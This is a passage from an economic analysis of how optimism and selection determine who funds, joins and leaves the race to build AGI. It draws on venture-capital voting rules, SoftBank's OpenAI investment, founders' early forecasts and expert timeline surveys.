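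Laboratories also have staff, boards and colleagues who can argue with an optimist. *Entrepreneurs' Overoptimism During The Early Life Course Of The Firm* (2016) found that over-optimistic people in the Netherlands tended to stay over-optimistic if they worked alone, but not if their new firms had employees. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of large American firms that did not overestimate on average, but they also cite finance chiefs at major corporations who were far too sure of their forecasts. These executives gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 80% of the time but contained it only about 52% of the time, a shortfall of about 28 percentage points, compared with 21 points among the Utah owners.

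Large organisations may therefore be better at avoiding excessive optimism than excessive certainty, at least when they can check their forecasts within a year. A research laboratory may wait a decade to learn whether its central forecast was right.

Finally, the inventors who carried on were mostly spending their own time and savings, and needed nobody's permission. A laboratory with hundreds of staff and expensive equipment cannot be run in its founder's spare time, and it will close if nobody else is willing to pay for it, however hopeful the founder is.

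## How do investors decide which optimists can keep going?

When investors pay for a race, their beliefs determine when it ends. Suppose Ana, the most hopeful of the five candidates, finds an investor who will pay her costs of $1 million a year in return for half of the $50 million prize. She then has only her time to lose, so she would continue long after her own belief had fallen below 10%. The investor pays all the costs for half the prize, and so breaks even at a belief of 20%. Once the investor's belief drops below that, Ana has to find another backer or stop.

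### A few believers can set the price

How hard it is for an optimist to find a backer depends on how many people she has to convince. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that a share's price reflects the views of the people who buy it. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981) calls these buyers "the most optimistic minority". *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity* (Flynn, 2003) explains Miller's theory with investors who can each hold one share.

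Suppose ten investors value a share in a company at $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and the company has three shares to sell. It can charge as much as $80, because the investors at $80, $90 and $100 will all pay that. The average valuation is $55, but the other seven investors don't buy.

Disagreement alone raises the price. If the ten valuations ran from $46 to $64 in steps of $2, the average would still be $55, but three shares would sell for at most $60 each. A project that divides opinion can therefore raise money on better terms than one that everybody finds fairly promising.

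This works only while the company needs a small part of the money available. If it had to sell seven shares, the price could be no higher than $40, which is below the average valuation. A startup can raise $2 million from a few optimists, but a laboratory that wants tens of billions has to persuade less optimistic investors or find optimists who are very rich.

In a public market, doubters can bet against a company by selling short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If the two most doubtful investors each did this, buyers would have to absorb five shares, and the price could be no higher than $60. But Flynn argues that short selling seldom brings a price down to the average view. Short sellers have to put up collateral, many funds may not sell short at all, and a doubter who is right can still lose money if the optimists become more excited first.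 In a private company there are usually no shares to borrow, so doubters can only decline to invest.

*Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* tested Miller's theory on listed companies. Shares were systematically overvalued when investors disagreed and short selling was difficult, but not when only one of these was true. A private startup with a controversial technology meets both conditions, though its investors negotiate terms that ordinary shareholders don't get, which may protect them if they overpay.

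The price also depends on which investors are buying. Flynn describes the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell, which agreed in 1907 to split their profits 60–40. Their shares should have traded in the same ratio, but researchers found gaps of up to 35%. The shares traded mainly in different countries, and each moved with its local market.

### One convinced partner

Many venture capital firms have rules that let a single optimist approve an investment. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, of which 35 replied. For seed funding, the earliest stage of investment, 60% of respondents let one partner approve a deal whatever the others thought. Another 30% did so unless somebody used a veto. At the next stage only 20% let one partner decide, and the share was lower still for more mature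 companies.

The firms say they do this to "catch outliers", according to Malenko, Nanda and colleagues in *Catching outliers*. Most startups fail and a few return many times the money invested, so missing a great company costs much more than backing a bad one.

Suppose a committee has ten partners, about the average in the survey, who judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of liking an excellent but odd company. The company gets funded 97% of the time if one partner's support is enough, but only 5% of the time if a majority must agree. The one-champion rule also funds many more bad companies. If each partner has a 10% chance of liking a bad company, it gets funded 65% of the time under that rule and almost never under majority rule.

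Malenko and colleagues use a model to explain when this is worth doing. In the model, each partner sees a different aspect of the company, such as its team or its market, and the best companies tend to be extraordinary in one respect and mediocre in the others. In their example, five partners make 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost or more is 56% if one champion is enough, 20% under majority voting and 15% if everyone must agree. The champion rule loses its advantage when a company's value is more likely to come from being good at many things, and it works badly when partners push projects that benefit themselves.

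After missing many companies that later succeeded, the venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson adopted a rule that one partner's yes vote was enough to approve an investment. But *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) warns that changing the number of votes needed may not have the intended effect. Partners might, for instance, become more careful about voting yes when a single yes commits everybody's money.

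Some evidence suggests that startups that divide opinion do better. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 67 competitions in which judges separately scored 2,650 startups. When two startups had the same average score, the one that divided the judges more tended to do better. Disagreement 20% above average was associated with a third more funding and a 2.5% higher likelihood of reaching $1 million in yearly revenue. Divisive startups were no more likely to close, so the judges weren't just disagreeing about the riskiest ones.

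One of Gius's examples is Airbnb. The investor Fred Wilson turned it down because he couldn't imagine air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel room, while Paul Graham, who founded the startup programme Y Combinator, was enthusiastic. Gius argues that an idea everyone likes will soon have imitators, so the valuable ideas are ones that some informed people reject.

The funding result is the weakest part of this evidence because, if one enthusiast is enough to get a company funded, divisive companies will raise more money even if they are no better. Gius found signs of this among the half of startups with the least distinctive ideas. Those that divided the judges raised more but were no more likely to reach $1 million in revenue. For distinctive ideas, disagreement predicted revenue too. An unproven technology is about as distinctive as an idea can be, so a believer may be right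 to ignore sceptical colleagues. But the competitions were mostly for young companies already moving toward a product, so they provide little evidence about goals that might be impossible.

### Lenders need more persuading

A shareholder gets part of whatever a company becomes worth, while a lender gets back at most the loan plus interest. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a fifth of a company that will be worth $5 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is 10%. A lender who provides the same $100 million for a year at 10% interest receives $110 million if the company succeeds, and so needs a 91% chance of success to break even.

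Optimistic founders often like debt because they expect to repay it and keep the remaining profits. In *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006), optimists choose short-term loans. If early results are bad, the founder can't repay, and the lender takes control and switches to a safer plan. The optimist would have ignored the bad results and continued. He accepts the arrangement because he is sure he will never miss the payment, and the lender accepts it because the lender thinks he might.

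Landier and Thesmar compared French founders' forecasts with their firms' later performance and found that founders who had expected too much used more short-term debt. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) similarly argues that optimistic managers accept tighter covenants, the conditions attached to a loan, unless the lender shares their prior beliefs. Debt can therefore put skeptical lenders in charge of a project when the evidence turns against it.

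But lenders don't need to believe in the project if they can take something else when it fails. If the lender in the example could seize assets worth $60 million, an 80% chance of success would be enough. An optimist who already owns assets worth more than the loan and interest can borrow even from people who think the new project is hopeless.

### Would investors rather back a realist?

An overconfident founder would be harder to stop than a realistic one, but may also work harder. *A Theory of Entrepreneurial Overconfidence, Effort, and Firm Outcomes* (Everett and Fairchild, 2015) models a founder whose chance of success depends on effort and ability. She bears the whole burden of her effort but owns only part of the company, so she works less than a sole owner would. Overconfidence can make up for this. In the model, a founder who owns half the company and believes she has twice her actual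 ability works exactly as hard as a realist who owns all of it.

Berman and Heller (2021), in *Naive Analytics Equilibrium*, consider people whose efforts make each other more productive. Someone who overrates her own contribution works harder, her colleagues respond by working harder too, and they can all end up better off than a team of realists. This might help explain why overconfidence persists among entrepreneurs.

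In Everett and Fairchild's model, however, overconfidence also leads founders to choose risky projects over safe ones that are worth more. In a race toward an uncertain goal, hard work helps only if the goal is feasible. An investor might want a founder who is overconfident about how much her effort matters but realistic about whether the goal is feasible, though such a person may be hard to find.

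Venture investors deal with this partly by paying in stages. Suppose Ana's investor initially thinks there is a 40% chance that her goal is feasible, and expects to see a prototype within a year. She has an 80% chance of building it in time if the goal is feasible and a 20% chance if it isn't. If she fails, everyone should divide their odds of feasibility by four. The investor's belief falls to 14%, which is below the 20% needed to justify another year, so the investor stops funding her. Ana's belief falls only from 60% to 27%, so she would have continued.

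Staged funding therefore filters out optimists who miss their milestones if the funder is less optimistic than the founder. An investor who began at 60%, like Ana, would also have dropped to 27% after the missed prototype, and would pay for another year. If Ana's first investor leaves and they disagreed only because their priors differed, she can look for another who shares her prior.

Which optimists keep their funding also depends on what the milestones measure. A working prototype is evidence about the technology, while rising sales are evidence that customers want the current product. Rising sales can therefore keep investors funding a company whether or not its final goal is feasible.

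### Who is paying for the AGI race?

AGI developers need too much money to rely on the believers at the top of Miller's list, unless those believers can raise money from other people. The clearest example is SoftBank, the Japanese investment group run by Masayoshi Son. It paid OpenAI $10 billion on each of April 1, July 1 and October 1, 2026, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's results. Among outside shareholders, only Microsoft owns more.

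SoftBank raised much of the money by borrowing and selling other assets. *孙正义人生最后一场豪赌，OpenAI能让他再封神吗？* (小账本大生活, 2026), from a self-published Chinese finance column, lists the sale of SoftBank's Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion in October 2025, a $40 billion short-term loan in March 2026, and loans secured on shares in the chip designer Arm. The Arm-backed loans grew from $8.5 billion in 2023 to $25 billion. SoftBank paid the last $10 billion with bonds and has since repaid the part of the short-term loan it used for the payments.

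A bank that lends against Arm shares doesn't have to believe OpenAI will succeed. Lenders seem to have been more careful when OpenAI's own shares were the security. In May 2026, 每经网 reported in a headline that SoftBank had cut its target for such a loan from $10 billion to $6 billion. By November SoftBank had raised the full $10 billion, but with safeguards tied to the shares (Singh, 2026, *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*).

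The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have borrowed even more. Reuters reported in November 2026 that they were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). These companies already have large, profitable businesses to repay their debts from. A pension fund that buys their bonds is betting that they will stay solvent, and may have no view on AGI.

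Son's public reasons for investing concern AI in general. On November 18, 2026, according to 小账本大生活, he told an audience in Tokyo that AI was only beginning and that people who called it a bubble were missing the point. He regretted that SoftBank had lacked the money to keep investing after the dot-com crash of 2000, and said this was the time to lay the foundations for future growth. An investor who expected AGI within a few years and one who expected AI to be as profitable as the internet could both have said this.

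### What happened when AI shares fell

Falling share prices and a loss at SoftBank gave doubters a chance to be heard in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5 to close about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported that month. On November 10, SoftBank announced a quarterly loss of 1.12 trillion yen, about $7.1 billion. It was the group's first net loss in almost two years, and analysts had expected a profit, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). On November 20, two days after Son's speech, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.6% amid a wider decline in Asian technology shares, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

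小账本大生活 reports that the shares closed two-thirds below their June peak. Around the same time, the yearly price of insuring SoftBank's debt against default reached 4.66% of the amount insured, or $466,000 for $10 million of debt, its highest level since October 2022.

Singh reports that SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, but SoftBank's do, and by late November SoftBank's stock market value was less than half the estimated value of its assets, net of debt. Singh interprets this as a discount on OpenAI. Miller's theory predicts such a discount, since doubters can sell SoftBank's shares, or sell them short, but can hardly bet against OpenAI directly. But the discount applies to all of SoftBank's holdings and debts, so it isn't a clean measure of what public investors think OpenAI is worth.

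SoftBank did not withdraw, but the fall was a weak test of its resolve. It had made its last promised payment on October 1, before the worst of the selling, so it had none left to withhold in November. It also could not easily have sold such a large private stake. The column says OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until after 2027.

A harder test will come when OpenAI needs more money. It lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $10 billion. According to the column, its internal projections allow for spending up to $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. That shortfall is more than four times what SoftBank has invested so far. If SoftBank's lenders demand higher interest, Son may be unable to pay for the next round even if he is still optimistic.

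### Founders whom shareholders can't remove

Listing on a stock exchange brings in many more investors, including doubters who buy because the price has fallen. Usually, shareholders who lose faith in a company's plan can elect a new board, which can replace management. Founders can prevent this by keeping most of the votes even when they sell most of the shares.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's filing to go public, dated October 26, gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the votes. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that control. They lose it once the number of founders in the holding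 company has been below three for 90 days.

A shareholder who decides that Anthropic is chasing something impossible can therefore sell, but can't vote to stop it. The founders can keep going even if most shareholders doubt them. However, the trust chooses most of the board and could in principle choose directors who disagree with the founders. The arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who want the company to move faster, so it doesn't always favour the optimists.

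Founders with voting control still need money for computers. If the share price falls, the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Raising $10 billion takes 2% of a company worth $500 billion but 10% of one worth $100 billion. Founders with ordinary shares could eventually lose control by selling that many. Founders guaranteed 50.1% of the votes can keep selling at low prices for as long as anybody will buy. Skeptical shareholders can stop them only by refusing to provide new money, and that works only if the company can't fund itself from revenue.

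### Investors who don't need AGI

Investors can fund AI companies without expecting any of them to build AGI. Nvidia's investments in AI companies had passed $40 billion for 2026 by May, according to another headline on 每经网. Nvidia sells the chips that these companies use, so it can profit from the race even if nobody builds AGI.

Even an investor with no such side business may not need to think AGI is likely. SoftBank's valuation of its stake implies that OpenAI is worth about $770 billion. Suppose the company would be worth $5 trillion if it built AGI and $600 billion if it only sold useful software. An investor who bought in at $770 billion would then expect to break even if they put the chance of AGI at about 4%. If the software business were worth $300 billion, they would have to put the chance at 10%, and if it were worth $800 billion, they wouldn't need to believe in AGI at all. The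 price alone therefore doesn't show whether an investor expects AGI or just values the software business highly.

Of the two kinds of investor, those investing in the hope of AGI should care most about whether the models are becoming more general, and might tolerate years of losses, while those who want ordinary profits should care about sales, costs and competition. According to 小账本大生活, OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is excellent news for investors who want ordinary profits, but only indirect evidence of progress toward AGI.

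Founders who expect AGI soon can therefore raise money from people who don't, as long as their products sell well enough in the meantime. This makes the AGI race different from the basic race, in which a racer earns nothing until it reaches the goal. It also makes a collapse in funding weak evidence against AGI, because investors might leave over disappointing sales without having changed their minds about the technology. Founders would then have to stop even if they were still convinced that AGI was near.

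## Who joined the race to artificial general intelligence, and who left it?

Most founders of the leading AGI companies started out more hopeful than other AI researchers, as we would expect if belief determines who joins the race. Most of the people who left had not lost that hope, so its loss doesn't explain their leaving. They ran short of money or took a better offer, and many are still trying to build AGI somewhere else.

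### What other researchers expected

Several polls indicate what AI researchers thought when the companies began. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes an informal poll at a 2006 conference. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the results of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a poll of senior researchers honoured as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) each report a survey of machine-learning researchers.

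| Year | Who answered | What the question was about | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | People at an AI conference | Computers that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never |
| 2012–13 | People at an AGI conference | Machines that do most jobs as well as a typical human | Even odds by 2040 |
| 2012–13 | Some of the most-cited AI authors | The same | Even odds by 2050 |
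| 2016 | AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | None said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10–25 years, 67.5% said longer, 25% said never |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance within 9 years, 50% within 45 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | Machines that do almost every task people can do | Even odds by 2060 |

These surveys have their own flaws, including selection. Many of those polled in 2006 were probably students, and some may have thought the question covered consciousness. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most-cited authors. Still, the typical answer in every group was that it would take at least 25 years for the chance of such machines to reach 50%.

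Many researchers allowed for a small chance of something sooner, and a small chance can justify entering a race. A 10% chance within nine years is a little over 1% a year. A laboratory that cost $10 million a year and had a tenth of that chance would break even if the prize were about $8.5 billion. SoftBank's valuation of its stake now implies that OpenAI alone is worth about $770 billion. A researcher with average views who had foreseen a prize that large would have had good reason to join, so doubts about feasibility can't fully explain why so few did. Many researchers probably expected a much smaller prize, or didn't think they could capture it.

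### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A few months earlier, Legg had published a forecast on his blog, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, as he had been predicting for a decade, and he was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. People at the AGI conference were already enthusiasts, but the typical one saw even odds of its arrival only by 2040, four years after Legg's range ended.

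A reader, Carl Shulman, objected that people with similar knowledge would give very different dates. Legg replied that the few people he had asked mostly agreed with him, but that this was "quite likely a selection bias", in whom he had asked and in who studied the subject at all. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed with Legg. Legg answered that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field he thought unlikely to help.

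This looks more like a difference in priors than in private signals. Legg had based his forecast on the growth of supercomputers and on published neuroscience, which Tenenbaum could read too. But Legg may have been less unusual than he seemed. He wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers because they feared other academics would think them cranks.

According to TIME, Legg used to bring up how soon AGI might arrive to see how people reacted, and many found the idea "completely bonkers." He thought being comfortable with the idea was an important quality. If he also looked for that quality in the people he worked with, DeepMind's early staff would have been more optimistic than the pool of researchers it could have hired from.

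Hassabis seems to have been less sure about the date. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he recalled that AI was obviously "the biggest thing" to him, but he didn't know whether it could be done in his lifetime. He told Fast Company, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*, that the company might have been 20 years too early, but nobody knew, so "we had to try it."

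Hassabis's doubts grew when DeepMind tried to teach a program to play the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, he remembers that for months the program could not win a point. The company had raised only a couple of million dollars and was running out of money. The founders were taking no salary, and he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

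Hassabis gave these interviews long after DeepMind had succeeded, so Legg's blog post is better evidence of what the founders believed at the start. Hassabis also said he would have worked on AI anyway, in a university if necessary. This complicates the link between confidence and joining the race, because someone who would happily spend his life on a problem gives up little by working on it, so he needs less confidence that he can solve it.

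He also told Fortune (2026) that he knew DeepMind would have the field to itself for four or five years. A race with few rivals can be worth joining even for someone who isn't especially hopeful about the goal, as with Queloz's search for planets.

### OpenAI

Many of the emails between OpenAI's founders became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They are a better record than interviews because they were written at the time. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He took for granted that AI could be built and was concerned about who would build it.

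OpenAI's founders said in their public launch statement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach (quoted in AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research*, 2015). In private, Musk wrote in February 2016 that the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing.

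By July 2017 Sutskever was much more hopeful. He told Musk in an email that computers might be fast enough in as little as four years for an overnight experiment to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments. He also expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would consistently win programming competitions. Neither had happened by July 2020. He was also asking for many more computers in the email, which gave him a reason to sound confident. In 2019, he and Brockman told the public in *The OpenAI Mission* only that it was reasonable to take AGI seriously, "though it's hard to know how far away it is."

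Low pay may also have selected for believers. OpenAI first offered the founding team salaries of $175,000, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Few people would give up a million dollars a year for a goal they thought was hopeless. But OpenAI soon weakened this effect. The day after the launch, the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 because they feared that DeepMind would try to hire the team away.

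### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a strong belief that more computing power and data could lead to AGI. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said they had seen AI systems improve at all kinds of tasks as they used more of both. They were measuring this on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and they forecast that it would hold for models costing up to $10 billion.

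Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that in 2019 he had thought of this as a 50/50 bet, but "much more likely than anyone thinks." So an optimist in this race could be someone who gave even odds to an idea most researchers dismissed.

The founders saw the evidence early, which is a kind of private signal. But OpenAI published similar measurements in January 2020, so people who still disagreed after that were presumably interpreting the same results differently.

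Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over how seriously to take safety. Amodei told CFR that the leaders generally shared the founders' belief in scaling, though he told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed in it "even more so than most people there". The founders may therefore have been unusually optimistic even for OpenAI, but someone just as optimistic about scaling who was content with OpenAI's approach to safety had no reason to leave with them.

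### Joining so as not to lose

The big technology companies had another reason to race, which the basic model leaves out. A racer that loses the basic race gets nothing, but an established company could also lose the business it already has. Let L be the value of that business, and suppose that a rival will keep going until it succeeds, if the goal is feasible. Winning is then worth b + L to the company, because it gains the prize and also avoids the loss. The break-even belief becomes

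p* = c / (λ(b + L)).

In the usual race, with a $50 million prize, a company should race if it puts feasibility above 10%. If it also has $50 million to lose, the threshold falls to 5%, so Emil, who put feasibility at 8% and stayed out, would now join. With $450 million to lose, the threshold would be 1%.

Microsoft joined the race after its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, changed his mind about it. In June 2019, he wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft had fallen far behind Google in training AI models. He said he had at first been dismissive of the work at OpenAI and Google but had since become very worried. A month later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Scott's email became public in the American government's antitrust case against Google.

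Google and Meta have both justified their spending on AI by arguing that investing too little would be worse than investing too much. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was far greater, partly because Google could find other uses for the computers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being late to superintelligence would be worse. An executive can make this argument while thinking that AGI is fairly unlikely, though that doesn't mean Pichai or Zuckerberg thinks so. In 2014, Google had also bought DeepMind, a company of people who believed in AGI.

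Musk's company xAI is harder to classify. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He had helped start OpenAI largely because he feared what would happen if DeepMind won, and in 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." He clearly believed that AGI was feasible, but he also wanted to keep it out of other people's hands. Altman's remark about Google suggests that OpenAI, too, was founded partly as insurance against a rival building AGI first.

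The leading Chinese laboratories joined for different reasons. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund and said that its goal was AGI. Like the early DeepMind, the company showed little interest in selling products at first. Amodei told CFR that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering of the leading American laboratories. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive also named AGI as his company's main goal. But Alibaba rents out computing power and can profit from AI whether or not anyone reaches AGI, so its stated goal is weaker evidence of conviction than DeepSeek's early neglect of revenue.

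### Why people left

Leaving aside people who resigned over safety, these are some of the best-known departures and retreats:

| Who | When | Main reason | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, from OpenAI | 2018 | Too little money to catch Google, and a dispute over control | Founded xAI |
| Inflection's chief executive, chief scientist and most of its staff | 2024 | A better offer, in a costly market | Joined Microsoft |
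| Adept's chief executive and part of its team | 2024 | The cost of developing its own models | Joined Amazon |
| Character.AI's founders | 2024 | A better offer, and good models available from other companies | Joined Google |
| 01.AI, a Chinese startup | 2025 | The cost of very large models | Turned to smaller models and business products |
| Yann LeCun, from Meta | 2025 | Doubt about large language models | Founded a company to try another method |

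Nobody in the table left because they had decided AGI was impossible. In 2018, Musk thought DeepMind might well build it. He told OpenAI's leaders that January that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in December he put their chance of being relevant, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." He thought they needed billions of dollars a year. He resembles the follower in Lippman and McCardle's model, who drops out because someone else is too far ahead.

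Musk left OpenAI over control as well as money. In 2017 he had negotiated for control of a planned for-profit company, and Brockman and Sutskever objected that he might end up with sole control of AGI. He then told them that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. In 2018 OpenAI said that he was leaving its board to avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla. That explanation left out the disputes in the emails, so the public reasons for the other departures may be incomplete too.

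Inflection is the clearest example of people leaving for a better offer. Suleyman co-founded the company after leaving Google, and it had raised more than $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* announced that he and another founder, Karén Simonyan, were leaving to start a new division, Microsoft AI. The rest of the company gave up on its chatbot, Pi, and turned to building chatbots for businesses. Fortune (2024) noted that Pi's millions of weekly users were apparently not enough in such a crowded and expensive field. A year later, Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) described the company as focusing more on practical business uses and less on "chasing superintelligence."

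Adept, which made software agents, said that continuing to develop its own general-purpose models would have meant spending too much effort on fundraising. Character.AI said that it could now make more use of other companies' models. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, argued that only the largest companies could afford to train the biggest models. None of these reasons implies that AGI is out of reach.

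The deals of 2024 resemble the buyouts in Narayanan's model, but in the model, the doubters take the money and stop. Inflection's investors were due to get their money back, according to Bloomberg's source, while Suleyman and Simonyan carried on with a richer backer. Microsoft could hire them without being more optimistic than they were, because it had more money.

LeCun is the best example of someone who left because of his beliefs. He had argued for years that large language models would not reach human-level intelligence, but he did not doubt that other methods could. After leaving Meta, he started a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. It would be a mistake to count him as a pessimist about AGI, or to read the survey of 475 researchers as pessimistic about it.

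Doubt may still have played a larger part than the stated reasons suggest. A founder negotiating with a bigger laboratory has no reason to announce that the goal looks hopeless. A startup can also run short of money because its investors have doubts, though those investors may doubt only that the startup can keep up with its competitors. Apart from LeCun's, the departures fit an explanation based on money and competition better than they fit the neat order in which Dora, Chen and Boris lost hope. On this record, belief explains who entered the race early much better than it explains who left.

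### When the race began to pay

Progress in AI has made it easier for doubters to join. In the basic race, belief falls steadily until somebody succeeds, but Amodei's has risen. He told Patel in early 2026 that he was 90% confident of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. In 2019 he gave even odds on a prediction that was not quite the same. If we treat the two as the same, his odds have risen from even to 9 to 1. Someone who put the chance at 10% in 2019 and learned as much from the evidence would now be at 50%.

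The products have also begun to pay for the research. If racing brings in revenue of R a year, the break-even belief in the basic race falls to

p* = (c − R) / (λb).

With the usual costs of $1 million a year, revenue of $800,000 lowers the break-even belief from 10% to 2%, and all five candidates join. Once revenue exceeds costs, even someone who is sure AGI is impossible can join for profit.

Anthropic has come close to this position. Amodei told Patel that the company's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. But he also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Committing that much requires great confidence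 in future demand for AI, though that demand need not depend on AGI.

The sorting is therefore probably weaker among people who joined recently. An engineer who takes a job at one of these companies today may just want interesting work at a successful firm, and an executive who approves a new data centre may be thinking about next year's sales. They should bring the average belief inside the companies closer to the average outside. But Hassabis, Altman and Amodei still run the laboratories they helped found, and all three entered when most researchers thought AGI was decades away.

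## Do AGI builders expect it soon because of selection or because they know more?

The people building AGI tend to expect it soon. In the autumn of 2026, Hassabis and Legg both expected some form of AGI before 2030. That spring, the typical expert on a large forecasting panel expected it in about 2050.

Selection could explain why AGI builders expect it sooner than outsiders do, because people who expected AGI soon had more reason to found or join an AGI company. Builders may also know more than outsiders, since they see their own results months before anyone else. Or they may have an interest in saying AGI is near, whatever they believe, because it helps them attract money and staff.

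These three explanations could all be true of the same person, but they predict different things. If selection is the cause, builders should have had short timelines before they had any private evidence, and the disagreement should continue after that evidence becomes public. If builders know more, they should forecast better than outsiders, especially about the next year or two, and outsiders should adopt their view as results become public. If builders are talking up their companies, their private timelines should be longer than their public ones, and they should keep postponing the promised date as it gets closer.

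### A gap of two decades

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an AI Impacts analysis of public predictions about human-level AI, makes an early argument for selection. The typical AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the typical AI researcher outside AGI. People outside AI mostly gave even later dates.

AI Impacts reasoned that hopeful people are more likely to go into AI, so experts would give earlier dates for AGI than randomly chosen people who had learned the same facts.

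Most of the resulting error should be in the smaller group's forecasts. Suppose 100 AGI researchers and 900 other AI researchers know equally much, but the AGI researchers' average date is 20 years earlier. The average for all 1,000 is then 18 years later than the AGI researchers' average and two years earlier than the others'. Yet of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

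AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could also explain the gap, because AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't. It therefore treated the two decades as a probable upper limit on the bias between the two groups of researchers. The futurists in the data are weak evidence for selection, because they gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers and presumably knew less about AI. But the data included only six of their predictions since 2000.

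### Comparing dates in 2026

The best recent evidence on outsiders' views comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 members, who come from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations. In April and May 2026, the institute asked both the panel and a group of superforecasters about AGI, and it published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

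Hassabis gave his latest forecast in October, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Legg gave his in November, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people typically do | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
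| Hassabis | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| Panel experts | A product that beats 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 2047 |

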